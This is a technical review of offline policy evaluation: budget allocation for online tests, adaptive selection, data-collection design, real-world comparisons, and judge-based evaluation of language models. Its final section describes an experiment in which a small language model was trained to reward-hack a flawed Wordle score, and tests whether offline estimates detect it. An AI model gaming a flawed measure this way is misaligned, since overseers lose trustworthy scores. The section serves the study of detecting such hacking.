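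The network depends heavily on its artificial tasks. When Yu and colleagues replaced the rewards in those tasks with random ones, its error doubled in grid navigation and sepsis treatment and became more than five times as large in tumour treatment and dispatch. They also trained a version that had no access to the log. Its error was only 3% higher in grid navigation and 30% higher in sepsis treatment, so most of the accuracy in those two settings came from what the network had learned from similar problems. The log mattered much more in tumour treatment and dispatch.

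If a clinic's patients resemble the artificial ones, this method could give a far better estimate from 50 records than any conventional method. If they differ, the estimate may be badly wrong, and the clinic is unlikely to be able to tell from 50 records. So far the method works only for tasks with a limited set of states and actions.

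## Spending a limited evaluation budget before online training

After ranking its sixteen candidate policies offline, the clinic can try some of them on new patients before committing to one. Patients are scarce, so the clinic has to decide which policies to test and how many patients to assign to each.

### Policies, episodes and steps

Researchers measure an online evaluation budget in policies, episodes or environment steps (single decisions). Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, count policies without specifying how long to test each one. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, count episodes, and Bozkurt and colleagues count steps. In the clinic, 1,000 steps are 1,000 patient-weeks, or 100 patients. The clinic could use those steps to test two policies or fifty, depending on how precisely it wants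 to measure each.

The conversion between episodes, steps and time varies widely. In some of their experiments, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov ran each policy for 100 episodes. On a simulated walking robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, that would take 100,000 steps per policy. One of the budgets that Bozkurt and colleagues use for such robots is 160,000 steps, which wouldn't cover two policies at that rate, yet they spread it over sixteen. Episodes can also end early. A robot that falls after 50 steps uses up a whole episode but only a twentieth of the steps, so testing a bad policy uses less of a step budget than testing a good one, but just as much of an episode budget. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, mention a data-centre cooling system where each step takes five minutes, so a million steps would take more than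 nine years.

Counting the budget in policies also leaves out how noisy the tests are. Suppose the clinic has a large pool of candidate policies whose true values average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and one patient's return has a standard deviation of 0.3. The clinic divides 100 patients equally among some randomly chosen candidates and keeps the one with the highest average return.

| Policies tested | Patients each | Value of the chosen policy, exact tests | Value of the chosen policy, these tests |
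|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.679 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.677 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.663 |

Testing more policies makes it likelier that an excellent one is among them, but harder to recognise it. Here the best compromise is 10 to 20 policies. (Five patients per policy would also miss most rare harms.)

### Expected online performance

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov propose reporting an algorithm's results for every budget. Suppose a researcher has trained $N$ policies with different settings and measured their values, sorted so that $V_1\le\dots\le V_N$. The result for a budget of $b$ is the average value of the best policy among $b$ picked at random, allowing repeats.

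The best of the $b$ picks is no better than $V_i$ only if every pick is among the $i$ lowest, which has probability $(i/N)^b$. Subtracting the probability that every pick is among the $i-1$ lowest gives the probability that the best pick is exactly $V_i$. The expected online performance is therefore

$$\hat\theta_b=\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right]$$

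For three policies worth 10, 50 and 90, this gives 50 with one pick, 67.8 with two and 76.7 with three. (The paper's printed formula has an extra factor of $1/N$, which would turn the 50 into 16.7.) Allowing repeats makes sense if the three policies are a sample from the many settings the researcher might have tried. A clinic choosing among three actual policies has no reason to pick one twice, so the figures without repeats apply, which are 50, 76.7 and 90.

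Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the formula to published results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Behavioural cloning imitates the logged actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) learns a value function but lowers its estimates for actions outside the log, and PLAS restricts the policy to actions that resemble logged ones.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | 1 policy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 |
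|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1794 | 2057 | 2179 | – | – | – | – |
| CQL | 30 | 1773 | 1954 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2603 | 2832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1475 | 1833 | 1996 | 2096 | 2316 | 2507 | – |

Cloning does slightly better than CQL for someone who can test only one to three policies, although its lead at one policy is barely 1%. CQL is 30% ahead when only the final figures are compared, but the algorithms had very different numbers of settings. Cloning had only three, so its row stops early and we can't tell from the data what it would reach with eight. CQL's final figure is 325 above that of PLAS, but the gap is only 96 at 15 policies each, so most of CQL's apparent advantage comes from trying twice as many settings.

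To check whether unequal tuning was the whole explanation, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave three algorithms the same number of settings on tasks in energy management, stock trading and industrial control. Cloning was again competitive when the budget was small. All of these algorithms date from 2021 or earlier, and the two 2026 studies of training budgets discussed below use newer ones but leave out cloning, so they don't show whether it still does well with few tests.

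Regret at $k$, plotted for every $k$, gives the same kind of curve for comparing ways of choosing which policies to test. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov tried FQE, the temporal-difference error and similarity to the logged actions. No method was best in every case, and random selection was competitive at small budgets and occasionally the best. Expected online performance counts only the best policy found, but finding the policy with value 90 may require running the one with value 10. This is harmless in a simulator but could seriously harm patients in a clinic.

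### Using each result to choose the next test

Choosing policies to test at random uses as much of the budget on policies that look poor as on promising ones. Konyushkova and colleagues instead choose each test using everything learned so far, a procedure they call active offline policy selection.

1. Estimate every candidate's value from the log with FQE.
2. For each pair of candidates, compute the average distance $d$ between the actions they would take in a sample of logged states.
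3. Treat all the true values as one joint normal distribution, a Gaussian process, in which the covariance between two policies is $\sigma^2e^{-d/\ell}$. Policies that act alike therefore have strongly correlated values. The offline estimates enter as noisy observations of the true values.
4. Give each policy a score equal to its current estimate plus a multiple of its uncertainty, and run the policy with the highest score for one episode.
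5. Update all the estimates with the new return and repeat. When the budget runs out, choose the policy with the highest estimate.

For policy $k$, with offline estimate $\rho_k$ and $N_k$ observed returns $r_k^i$, the direct evidence combines into

$$y_k=\frac{\rho_k/\sigma_\rho^2+\sum_i r_k^i/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_\rho^2+N_k/\sigma_r^2}$$

If offline estimates have an error of 0.1 and a patient's return has a standard deviation of 0.3, an offline estimate has the same weight as $(0.3/0.1)^2=9$ patients. If the offline estimate is 0.65 and nine patients' returns average 0.53, the combined estimate $y_k$ is the midpoint, 0.59. The Gaussian process then uses this evidence to update the estimates for similar policies. If two policies' values have a correlation of 0.8 and the second policy has no evidence of its own, a result that raises the first estimate by 0.05 raises the second by 0.04.

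Konyushkova and colleagues tested the procedure on nine simulated control tasks with 50 candidate policies each, and on four robot-arm tasks and three Atari games with 200 each. Within a few episodes, it picked a better policy than the one FQE ranked first. On the robot-arm tasks, it cut FQE's regret by more than half within 100 episodes. Testing each policy equally often, without offline estimates, did worse than FQE alone at every budget they considered, which is unsurprising when 200 policies share so few episodes.

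They also removed each component in turn. Sharing evidence between similar policies helped significantly in 11 of 12 comparisons, and it explains why increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 barely affected the procedure. Offline estimates from FQE always helped. Some other estimators ranked the policies nearly at random or worse, and starting without any offline estimates would have been better than using them. The model assumes that every offline estimate has the same error variance, but estimates are usually noisier for policies that differ greatly from those that generated the log.

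On a real robot arm that stacks objects, FQE already ranked the policies very well, and the procedure needed almost 200 evaluations to improve on it. Each evaluation consisted of five stacking attempts, one for each group of objects, so this modest gain took nearly 1,000 attempts. Improvement took fewer evaluations when the candidates were saved versions of one policy from different stages of training. After fitting the Gaussian process to earlier results, the researchers picked five of 69 versions to run, and all five scored 2–5% higher than the previous best.

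Adding uncertainty to the score makes the procedure favour policies about which little is known. Konyushkova and colleagues rely on a safety controller in the hardware to stop dangerous behaviour. A clinic has no such controller and would have to exclude risky policies before the first test.

### Choosing the policy that collects the data

Running a different policy from the one being evaluated can give a more precise estimate from the same number of episodes. Suppose the target policy picks action A, which has a reward of 1, with probability 0.9, and action B, which has a reward of 9, with probability 0.1. Its value is 1.8. If the analyst runs the target policy itself, the reward from each trial has a variance of 5.76. If the analyst instead picks A and B equally often and applies importance weights of 1.8 to A and 0.2 to B, every weighted reward is exactly 1.8, so a single trial gives the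 correct value.

In general, when rewards are fixed, the best probability for each action is proportional to the target policy's probability times the size of the reward. The analyst doesn't know the rewards before the test, but a rough guess from an old log is often enough. If the analyst guesses from the log that B's reward is 6, they would pick B 40% of the time, and the variance would be 0.135. A wrong guess makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because the analyst knows the probabilities used to collect the data.

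Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, extend this to many decisions. Their data-collecting policy $\mu$ is

$$\mu_t(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a\mid s)\sqrt{\hat q_t(s,a)}$$

where $\hat q_t(s,a)$ is the average squared return still to come if the target policy takes over after action $a$. This looks hard to estimate, but Liu and Zhang prove that $\hat q$ is itself an ordinary value function, for a task in which the reward $r$ is replaced by $2rq-r^2$. An analyst can therefore run FQE on the old log once to get $q$ and again to get $\hat q$. With an exact $\hat q$, per-decision importance sampling on the new data never has a higher variance than running the target policy.

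*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) works out how to choose actions when collecting data, given different amounts of prior knowledge, for one decision and a reward of 0 or 1. If the analyst knows the target policy and each action's success rate, the best design chooses each action with probability proportional to the target policy's probability for that action times the square root of its success rate. This design also earns at least as much reward as the target policy while it collects data. If the success rates are completely unknown, the safest design is to run the target policy itself. If the target policy is also unknown, the safest design is to choose actions uniformly at random.

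In the simplified clinic, where the preferred treatment works 80% of the time and the other 40%, the best design reduces the variance of a one-week test by only 3%. It does this by giving the preferred treatment 93% of the time instead of 90%. Large gains need many actions or very unequal rewards. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommendation service with 10,000 items, in which the target policy chose among the ten best. They found that 1,000 observations from a policy favouring the ten items with the highest rough estimates were as informative as 100,000 from uniform choice.

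A clinic may want one dataset that can evaluate several policies. The best design then depends on the average of the policies' squared probabilities for each action, not on their average probability. If one policy gives a drug 90% of the time and another 50%, and the drug does not affect success rates, the best design gives it 67% of the time. This is slightly more even than the policies' average of 70% because rare actions cause the largest weights.

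A design that lowers variance can be more dangerous to run. In the example with A and B, the best design takes action B five times as often as the target policy does. If B has a cost of 5 and A a cost of 1, the average cost per trial rises from 1.4 to 3. Chen and colleagues minimise the variance while requiring that, from every state, the expected future cost is at most $1+\epsilon$ times what it would be under the target policy. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the analyst could pick B up to 27.5% of the time, which still cuts the variance from 5.76 to 0.82. With $\epsilon=0$, the variance cannot be reduced in this example, because the informative action is also the costly one.

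Chen and colleagues set $\epsilon=0$ in their experiments and still found substantial savings. The table shows the total cost of matching the accuracy that running the target policy achieves at a cost of 1,000.

| Simulated robot | Liu and Zhang's design | With the safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,136 | 746 |
| Hopper | 824 | 552 |
| Double pendulum | 1,014 | 681 |
| Pendulum | 615 | 425 |
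| Walker | 1,031 | 694 |

In three of the five tasks, the unconstrained design had a higher cost than running the target policy. However, the constraint only limits cost relative to the target policy, so if that policy is dangerous, data collection may be just as dangerous. The guarantee also assumes accurate cost estimates, and Chen and colleagues recommend running the target policy when the old log is too small to provide them.

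### Paying for expert judgements

A clinic that can't ethically try a treatment may be able to pay doctors to judge what would have happened. Suppose the log lacks two combinations of patient and treatment. The target policy would spend 30% of its decisions on one and 10% on the other, and the doctors' judgements have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ judgements, the variance they add to the estimated reward per decision is

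$$\frac{0.3^2\times0.2^2}{n_1}+\frac{0.1^2\times0.3^2}{n_2}$$

The variance of the estimate is smallest when the number of judgements in each group is proportional to the policy's share for that group times the group's standard deviation, which here gives a ratio of two to one. With a budget of 90 judgements, a split of 60 and 30 gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.0095, only slightly lower than the 0.0100 from an equal split.

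The doctors' bias matters far more than the split. If they are 0.1 too optimistic about the more common combination, the estimate is 0.03 too high, however many judgements the clinic buys. The clinic therefore does better to spend part of the budget on cases where the log already contains the true outcome, to measure how far off the doctors are. For actions that do appear in the log, the analyst can also use the judgements only to fit the reward model in a doubly robust estimator, and use the recorded outcomes to correct the bias.

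### Measuring a policy or improving it

If training continues online, the clinic has to decide how many patients to use for measuring policies and how many for improving them. It also has to choose which policy to improve, and the one that is best now may not improve the most.

Bozkurt and colleagues give a small example with three rounds of training left, after which the team keeps the best policy it has produced. A safe training method produces a policy worth 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise one worth 0. A risky method produces a policy worth 3 or 2 with probability 0.1 each, and otherwise one worth 0. The safe method is better on average (0.9 against 0.5), but the best plan starts with the risky one because two rounds remain to obtain a policy worth 1. The advantage is tiny, with an expected final value of 1.527 against 1.521 for starting with the safe method. With only two rounds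 left and no policy worth more than 0 so far, the best plan starts with the safe method. The right choice therefore depends on the remaining budget as well as on the methods.

Two studies from 2026 turn this into a procedure. In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, Bozkurt and colleagues begin with sixteen pretrained policies in the order that FQE ranks them. Each round trains one policy for 10,000 steps and measures it for another 10,000. They then forecast its future values from its last two, allowing for more uncertainty after a surprising result:

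$$v_t=\beta_0+\beta_1v_{t-1}+\beta_2v_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_t)=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\varepsilon_{t-1}^2$$

For each policy that has had a turn, the method simulates 100 possible futures and takes the 95th percentile at each remaining round. The policy's score is the highest of these percentiles. Policies that haven't had a turn keep the behaviour policy's estimated value as their score. The next round goes to the policy with the highest score, so the method switches to another policy when the current one stops looking promising.

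They tested this on 16 logs from four simulated robots. A score of 0 is the value of a random policy, and 100 is the best value any candidate could have reached with the whole budget.

| Use of the budget | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None, deploy the top policy by offline estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Train the top policy by offline estimate | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Measure all sixteen equally, no training | 78.5 | 75.1 |
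| Adaptive selection and training | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Some scores fall as the budget grows because the best attainable value rises. Most of the improvement over offline selection comes from measurement alone. At the smaller budget, about ten episodes per policy were enough to find nearly the best pretrained policy, which scored 79.0. Adaptive training added 6.5 points on average, but the gain varied widely between logs. On Hopper with a log of random behaviour, no pretrained policy performed well, and adaptive training raised the score from 3.8 to 62.1. On one of the Walker logs, the best pretrained policy already scored 100. Training the policy that looked best offline on that log lowered its score from 22.7 to 6.1.

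The comparison omits an obvious baseline that tests all sixteen policies briefly and then spends the rest of the budget training the best one. Since brief tests worked so well, this simple plan might perform nearly as well as the adaptive one.

In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt and colleagues use simpler forecasts and larger budgets. A round now has 4,000 steps of training and 1,000 of measurement. The method first gives every candidate one round, without using offline estimates. It then fits a straight line to each policy's last few measured values and extends it a few rounds ahead. To choose the next policy, it subtracts each forecast from the best value so far, divides by the width of that forecast's error margin, and picks the policy with the lowest result. If the best value so far is 0.70, a policy with a forecast of 0.66 and a margin of 0.02 scores 2, while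 one with a forecast of 0.60 and a margin of 0.10 scores 1, so the more uncertain policy gets the next round.

| Use of the budget | 750,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None, best pretrained policy | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| Train one random policy | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Train all sixteen equally | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| Active selection | 76.6 | 82.3 |

These are averages over nine simulated tasks, from mazes to walking robots, with four repetitions each. Here training matters much more than choosing among the pretrained policies, since even the best of them scored below 30. The method has trouble when no policy improves early, because it then uses up the budget switching between them. At 750,000 steps, training a single random policy did better than the method on three of the 23 logs, including one from Hopper where it scored 55.4 to the method's 45.7.

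Results also depend on how many past values the line is fitted to. Using three lowered the average score by 5.6 points, and using five to seven lowered it by 1 to 2. (The text gives three as the main setting, but the comparison implies that it was four.)

### What to keep when training starts

A team that has chosen a policy to train must also decide how much to rely on the old log. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, suggest comparing the pretrained policy's return with the average return in the log. If the policy's return is clearly higher, training should protect what the policy has learned. If the log's average is clearly higher, training should keep using the log. If they are about equal, the choice should matter little.

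Li and colleagues describe training by how far performance drops and how far it recovers. Suppose the better of the two starting points has a performance of 0.60, which falls to 0.45 during training and later peaks at 0.70. The loss is then 0.15 and the recovery 0.25. By definition, the best performance equals the starting performance minus the loss plus the recovery, so this equation can't show which method to use, and they tested their advice separately.

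They combined 21 task-log pairs with three pretraining algorithms, giving 63 cases with ten repetitions each. To protect the policy, they either collected 5,000 steps of new data before updating the policy or kept the constraints from offline training. To keep using the log, they drew half of every training batch from it, with or without first resetting the policy's network to random values.

| Better approach in training | Policy better than log | About equal | Log better than policy |
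|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the policy | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Keep using the log | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The advice was right in 45 of the 63 cases and recommended the worse approach in three. Always protecting the policy would have been right in 27 cases. The prediction for the middle column was mostly wrong, but the differences there were usually small.

The training method also mattered. When the policy was better than the log, starting by collecting new data worked better than keeping the offline restraints in 27 of 32 cases, because the restraints also limited improvement. When the log was better, discarding everything the network had learned helped in 13 of 23 cases.

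This comparison also uses some of the evaluation budget, because the log already gives its own average return but measuring the policy's return requires running it. When Li and colleagues classified the cases by learned value estimates instead, accuracy fell from 71% to 51%, and the worse approach was recommended in 30% of cases. They ignore differences below 0.05, and the clinic would need about 170 patients to measure a difference of that size to within two standard errors.

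## How offline estimates have compared with real outcomes

In a simulator, researchers can run a policy thousands of times and compare its measured value with the offline estimate. Outside a simulator, the best check is a later online test of the same policy on the same population, reported with the test's own uncertainty.

One such test is weak evidence. Suppose the clinic's offline estimate for the doctor's rule is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.10. The clinic then treats 100 new patients under the rule, and their average return is 0.62, with a standard error of 0.03. The difference is 0.08, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.03^2}\approx0.104$. This result is consistent with an unbiased estimator, but also with one that is 0.28 too high on average. Forty such comparisons with independent errors would estimate the average bias to within about 0.03.

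Noise in the online tests also limits how well offline and online results can agree. If the true improvements and the online measurement errors have the same standard deviation, even a perfect offline method has a correlation of 0.71 with the online results.

### Recommendations and payments

Web companies can compare offline estimates with real outcomes many times because they routinely run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the current system or a new one. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compared offline estimates with the results of 39 online tests at the advertising company Criteo. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations and measured an outcome based on clicks.

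Each recommendation is a single decision, but it selects a ranked list of products. Six places can be filled from 100 products in about 860 billion ways, so the importance weights can be as extreme as those of a long episode. For one past test, Gilotte and colleagues looked for a cap on the weights that would let them detect a 1% improvement. The variance was low enough only with a cap below about 100, while the guaranteed limit on the bias was low enough only with a cap above $10^{23}$.

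They therefore capped the weights at 100 and tried to correct for what the cap removed. Dividing by the total remaining weight is the obvious correction, but it can fail when the cap affects some customers more than others. In their example, a tenth of customers are registered. A new system raises the performance on them from 10 to 12 and leaves it at 1 for everyone else, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If the cap removes 30% of the registered customers' weight and none of the others', the estimate is

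$$\frac{0.1\times0.7\times12+0.9\times1}{0.1\times0.7+0.9}\approx1.8$$

and the improvement looks like a loss. Normalising within each group gives the correct 2.1. Gilotte and colleagues tried this with groups of displays that had similar predicted rewards, and then with a separate correction for every display.

| Correction after capping | Correlation with online improvement | Share of predicted improvements that were real | Share of real improvements missed |
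|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| One for all displays | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| One per group | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| One per display | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The margins are 80% bootstrap intervals. The best method found most of the real improvements, but nearly half of its positive predictions were wrong. The offline estimates also had the advantage of using the control group's data from the same test, whereas a company predicting next month's results would have to cope with changes in users and products.

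*Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) reports much closer agreement between offline estimates and real outcomes. Adyen processes payments, and its recommender adjusts payment requests to make banks more likely to approve them. In one analysis, 58% of the company's A/B tests were flat or inconclusive, which wasted more than 20 weeks of testing a year. The existing policy normally takes the action with the highest predicted success, so Egg used the small part of the traffic where the policy explores at random and the action probabilities are known.

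Egg compared offline estimates with online results over a year of A/B tests. Estimates from ordinary and weighted importance sampling had a correlation above 0.8 with the online results in every week. Those from a fitted reward model correlated negatively, and those from the doubly robust estimator had a correlation close to zero. The variance of importance sampling mostly disappeared after about a million transactions. Egg doesn't give the number of tests, and describes the data both as "million-scale" and as billions of interactions.

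Adyen's 0.8 isn't directly comparable with Criteo's 0.49, because Gilotte and colleagues correlated improvements over the current system, while Egg describes correlating the values of the metric itself. Suppose approval rates vary between tests with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and new policies change them by about 1 point. An estimator that returned the old approval rate regardless of the new policy would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the online results. There is no evidence that this happened at Adyen, but correlations between improvements would rule it out.

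The doubly robust result is also puzzling. Egg suggests that the poor reward model caused it, but a doubly robust estimate with correct weights is right on average even if the model is wrong. A bad model can add variance, yet plain importance sampling did well on the same data. An error in the weights or the implementation could also explain the result.

Both companies' researchers recommend offline evaluation as a filter before A/B tests, not as a replacement for them. They also agree that rejecting a good system is a worse mistake than passing a bad one. If a bad system passes the filter, the A/B test will probably catch it after a few weeks, but nobody tests a good system that the filter rejects. A lenient threshold therefore makes sense. It is riskier in medicine, where a bad policy that passes the filter could harm the patients it is tested on.

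### Treatment policies in intensive care

Researchers often study learned treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors adjust fluids and drugs over several days, and hospitals record the treatments and outcomes. But sometimes very few patients' records are useful for evaluating a new policy.

Suppose a policy picks a treatment every four hours for three days, 18 decisions in all, and always picks the same treatment in the same state. Importance sampling then gives weight only to patients whose doctors made the policy's choice all 18 times. If doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each step, about 180 of 10,000 patients qualify. If they agree half the time, the expected number is 0.04. Patients with short stays are much more likely to match throughout, so if no long stays match, the log mostly provides evidence about people who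 recovered or died quickly.

Researchers rarely test these policies prospectively, partly because the offline evidence is weak and partly because the trials would have to be large. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18% needs about 6,000 patients in each group. Doctors must also be free to override a recommendation that looks dangerous, so the trial would measure the policy and the doctors together, while the offline estimate is for the policy alone.

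With no trial to check against, researchers often compare several estimators. Weng, Lee and colleagues did this for mechanical ventilation in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), using records from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. Every four hours, a policy chooses the volume of each breath, the pressure left in the lungs and the oxygen concentration. The researchers trained policies on measurements alone, on measurements with clinical notes, and on measurements with notes in which they had separated repeated text from new information. The third set of policies had the highest estimated values under FQE, weighted importance sampling, a weighted doubly robust estimator and a learned model.

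This agreement makes it less likely that the result is due to a quirk of one estimator. But all four use the same hospital records, and both weighted methods need estimates of how the doctors chose treatments. If the records omit something that influenced both treatment and outcome, all four can be wrong in the same direction. The patient descriptions are also used in both training and evaluation, so a change in the estimated value could come from a better policy or from a change in the estimators' errors.

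The four estimators also use the same reward. At each step, it is the change in blood oxygen saturation, counted only if saturation is below 95% both before and after, minus penalties for aggressive settings. A patient who stays at 96% therefore earns nothing, while one who falls from 96% to 88% and then recovers to 94% earns 6 points, because the fall isn't counted. There is no evidence that the learned policies exploit this, but if one did, four accurate estimators would all give it a high value.

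### Why long texts defeat importance weighting

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the importance weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token. If two similar models have a divergence of only 0.05 per token, their total divergence $D$ over 200 tokens is 10. Importance sampling needs about $e^D$ samples, so an analyst would need about 22,000 logged responses. At 500 tokens, the analyst would need about 72 billion. In a realistic log, nearly every weight is close to zero.

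Running a new model on stored prompts usually costs little, though, so evaluators don't need to guess what it would have written. Reliable grading, by people or by an expensive model, is scarcer.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, build their method on this difference in cost:

1. Each candidate model answers the same prompts, and a cheap language model (the judge) scores every answer.
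2. A more expensive grader scores a small share of the original model's answers.
3. The analyst fits a function that converts the cheap scores into predictions of the expensive ones, optionally allowing for the length of the answer.
4. The average converted score is the estimate for each candidate.
5. The expensive grader also scores a few answers from each candidate, to check that the conversion isn't too high or too low for that model.

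One study compared five model configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Converted scores ranked pairs of configurations correctly 94% of the time. Unconverted scores were correct 91% of the time, but their nominal 95% intervals never contained the true value.

Importance weighting did much worse. For the three configurations that clearly differed from the original, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. A copy of the original model with a different random seed should have had importance ratios of 1, but its effective sample size was only 26%, so the recorded probabilities were unreliable too. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the resulting estimates ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

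Their explanation is that the log lacked the kinds of answers the new models would give, and smoothing can't add them. Smoothing also pulls the weights towards 1, and when all the weights equal 1, the estimate is just the original model's score, whichever model is being evaluated. That would explain why the smoothed estimates had a root mean squared error of about 0.025, nearly the same as the converted scores. The ordinary configurations had similar true scores, so estimates close to the original model's score had small errors but didn't rank the configurations usefully.

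This test used GPT-5's scores as the ground truth, not human judgements or later outcomes. It therefore shows that a cheap judge can predict GPT-5's average scores, which is useful only if those scores reflect what users want. The final check detected one failure, in which the converted scores were 0.31 too high for a configuration that gave deliberately unhelpful answers.

The reported saving is also a little optimistic because it leaves out the 50 to 200 grades recommended for each new configuration. With a judge 16 times cheaper than GPT-5 and expensive grades for 5% of the original model's answers, evaluating five configurations costs about a fourteenth as much as grading everything. Including the recommended grades raises the cost to about a twelfth to a tenth.

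### Borrowing grades from similar answers

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, tested their method against human preferences. They assume that people have graded answers from older models but not from the new one. Their estimate starts with cheap judges' scores for the new model's answers and corrects them using the judges' errors on the old ones:

$$\hat J=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(g_i-\hat g(z_i)\big)$$

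Here $\hat g$ is the judges' score, $\tilde z_j$ is a new answer with its prompt, and $g_i$ is the human grade for old answer $z_i$. The weights $w_i$ replace the probability ratios. They come from optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the least total distance, where the distance between two answers depends on how much they differ in meaning. The simplest form uses the judges' error on the most similar old answer as their error on each new answer.

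The table gives the average error in the new model's estimated win rate against other models. The first two columns are for Chatbot Arena, and the third is for RewardBench 2, another set of human preferences.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability ratios alone | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Doubly robust, estimated ratios | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
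| Judges' average error, unweighted | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| Optimal transport | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |
| One much larger judge, uncorrected | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

An error of 0.103 is still about ten percentage points, which could hide the difference between two good models. Optimal transport's advantage over doubly robust estimation also depends on how the analyst represents the text. When Xiang and colleagues used simple word counts on Chatbot Arena, the doubly robust errors fell to 0.023 for GPT-4 and 0.006 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 0.013 and 0.006 for optimal transport.

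The method assumes that judges make similar errors on similar answers. That is plausible for style and tone, but two solutions to an equation can be almost identical even though a single digit makes one of them wrong. The tests also used models that are several generations old, and all the tasks were single exchanges.

### Agents that act over many turns

Analysts can't always collect new data from an agent that browses websites or edits files, because running it may be expensive or unsafe. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead train a model of the environment on logged episodes. The agent acts, the model generates the environment's response, and the agent acts again. A separate component predicts the rewards. The researchers report that the method ranked agents accurately on a range of benchmark tasks,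 but these results are not evidence about deployed agents.

One part of Liu and colleagues' method deserves caution, because it steers the simulation towards environment responses after which the agent would probably do what the logged agents did. Suppose a website is equally likely to return page A or page B, and the agent would take the logged action with probability 0.9 on page A and 0.3 on page B. At full strength, with one action left, the steering makes page A three times as likely as page B in the simulation, although the real website's choice of page doesn't depend on what the agent will do next.

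Exact importance ratios wouldn't cause this distortion, because future ratios average 1 whichever page appears. The method loses that property because it leaves out the logging agents' probabilities, which are usually unknown. However, the simulation stays close to situations in the log, where the learned model is likely to be more accurate. That benefit may outweigh the distortion when ranking agents, but the distortion is still a reason to distrust the estimated value of any one agent.

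### Reward hacking in a word game

Reward hacking means scoring well on a flawed measure while doing worse at the real task. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a 2026 experiment on whether offline evaluation can detect reward hacking. The evidence comes from only one random seed and a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, which played a guessing game with 156 possible words and at most six turns.

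The flawed score gave more credit for right letters in the wrong place than in the right place. The true score rewarded solving the game quickly. Seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the model to imitate a scripted player that exploited the flawed score. A policy counted as a certified hacker if its flawed score rose and its true score fell when it played the game. The author then used weighted importance sampling to try to estimate each policy's flawed score from 2,000 games logged under an honest policy.

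| Policy | Measured flawed score | Offline estimate | Effective sample size, share of log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the flawed score, not hacking | 0.382 | 0.396 | 0.48 |
| Worse on both scores | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.12 |
| Best honest improver | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 |
| Mild hacker | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.00 |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.00 |
| Hacker that rarely solves the game | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 |

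The effective sample size collapsed for all three hackers the author evaluated offline, but it also fell below the reliability threshold of 0.05 for the best honest improver. It stayed above the threshold for a policy that was simply worse. A low effective sample size therefore showed that a policy had moved away from the log, not that it was hacking. It also didn't show that the estimate was wrong, since two of the four estimates with an effective sample size below the threshold matched the measured score to three decimal places, probably by luck.

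Even an accurate estimate of the flawed score would have made all three hackers look better than the honest logging policy, which scored about 0.40. One hacker solved 64.5% of games, against 58% for the logging policy, but took longer to do it. The damage showed only in the true score, which took speed into account.

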